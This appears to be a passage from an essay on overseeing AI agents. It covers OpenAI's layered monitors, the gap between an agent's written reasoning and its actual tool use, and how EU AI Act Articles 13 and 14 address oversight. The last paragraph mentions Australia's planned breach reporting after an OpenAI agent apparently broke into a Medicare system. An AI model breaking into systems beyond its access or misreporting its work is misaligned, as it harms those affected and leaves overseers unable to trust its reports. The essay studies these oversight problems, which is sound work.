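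This makes the report depend less on the incentives that shaped the answer. But it can't reveal a mistake that the model doesn't recognise, so the shared misunderstanding remains a problem for the operator.

OpenAI's newer monitoring uses several sources, some of which depend more than others on the agent's own words. The first layer detects patterns in the model's internal activity. Reviewer models then read the agent's reasoning and tool use, and other agents can examine the full record before deciding whether a person needs to see it. Chen's results suggest caution about the written reasoning, which may leave out what mattered. The record of tool use is safer to rely on because it shows which commands the agent ran, whatever it wrote about them. But the reviewers are also learned models, and nobody can list all the cases in which they will be wrong.

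For an ordinary user, the simplest independent check is often to look at the result. If an agent reports that it ran the tests, for example, the user can run them herself. But this takes time, and agents are useful mainly because they save time.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for what it calls high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. Article 13 covers the information that a provider must give to a deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. The Act doesn't use the terms unsound and inadequate knowledge, but most of its provisions address one or the other:

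| Provision | Requirement | Failure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 13(1) | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Both |
| 13(2) | Instructions are concise, complete, correct and clear | Unsound ("correct") and inadequate ("complete") |
| 13(3)(b) | Instructions state the system's accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it or create risks | Both |
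| 13(3)(f) | Where relevant, instructions explain how to collect, store and interpret logs | Inadequate |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Inadequate |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | Unsound |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Unsound |
| 14(4)(d) and (e) | Overseers can disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system | Neither |
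| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Unsound |

The last two rows need some explanation. A stop button lets an overseer act on what she knows, but it doesn't add to her knowledge. The rule requiring two people to check separately has exceptions, including some for law enforcement. Requiring separate checks is wise, because working in pairs did not help Skitka's students.

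Article 13's rules mostly concern the mental model, since people read instructions before they use a system. The article requires complete instructions but limits the warnings about risk to known or foreseeable circumstances. This limit is realistic for a learned system, but it leaves out failures that nobody foresaw. Article 14(4)(a) comes closest to the detection condition, but it doesn't specify how many anomalies an overseer must be able to detect. Neither article requires the signal that reveals a model's error to be independent of that model.

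These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even then, the two articles won't cover every system described here. Cars fall under separate EU vehicle rules, which may later include similar requirements. An agent that only helps someone write software is usually not high-risk. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is therefore unclear how the Act would treat an internal agent that reaches a live website during training.

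Articles 13 and 14 are about informing the people who use a system, and Services Australia was not using OpenAI's agent. Australia plans to address that gap. In November 2026, Albanese said that AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and that a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Infobae notes that the government's announcement did not set deadlines or define when a model is out of control. If OpenAI had been required to report immediately, the government could have learned of the Medicare break-in in August instead of September. It could have learned in June only if OpenAI had noticed the break-in then or the government's own systems had detected it.
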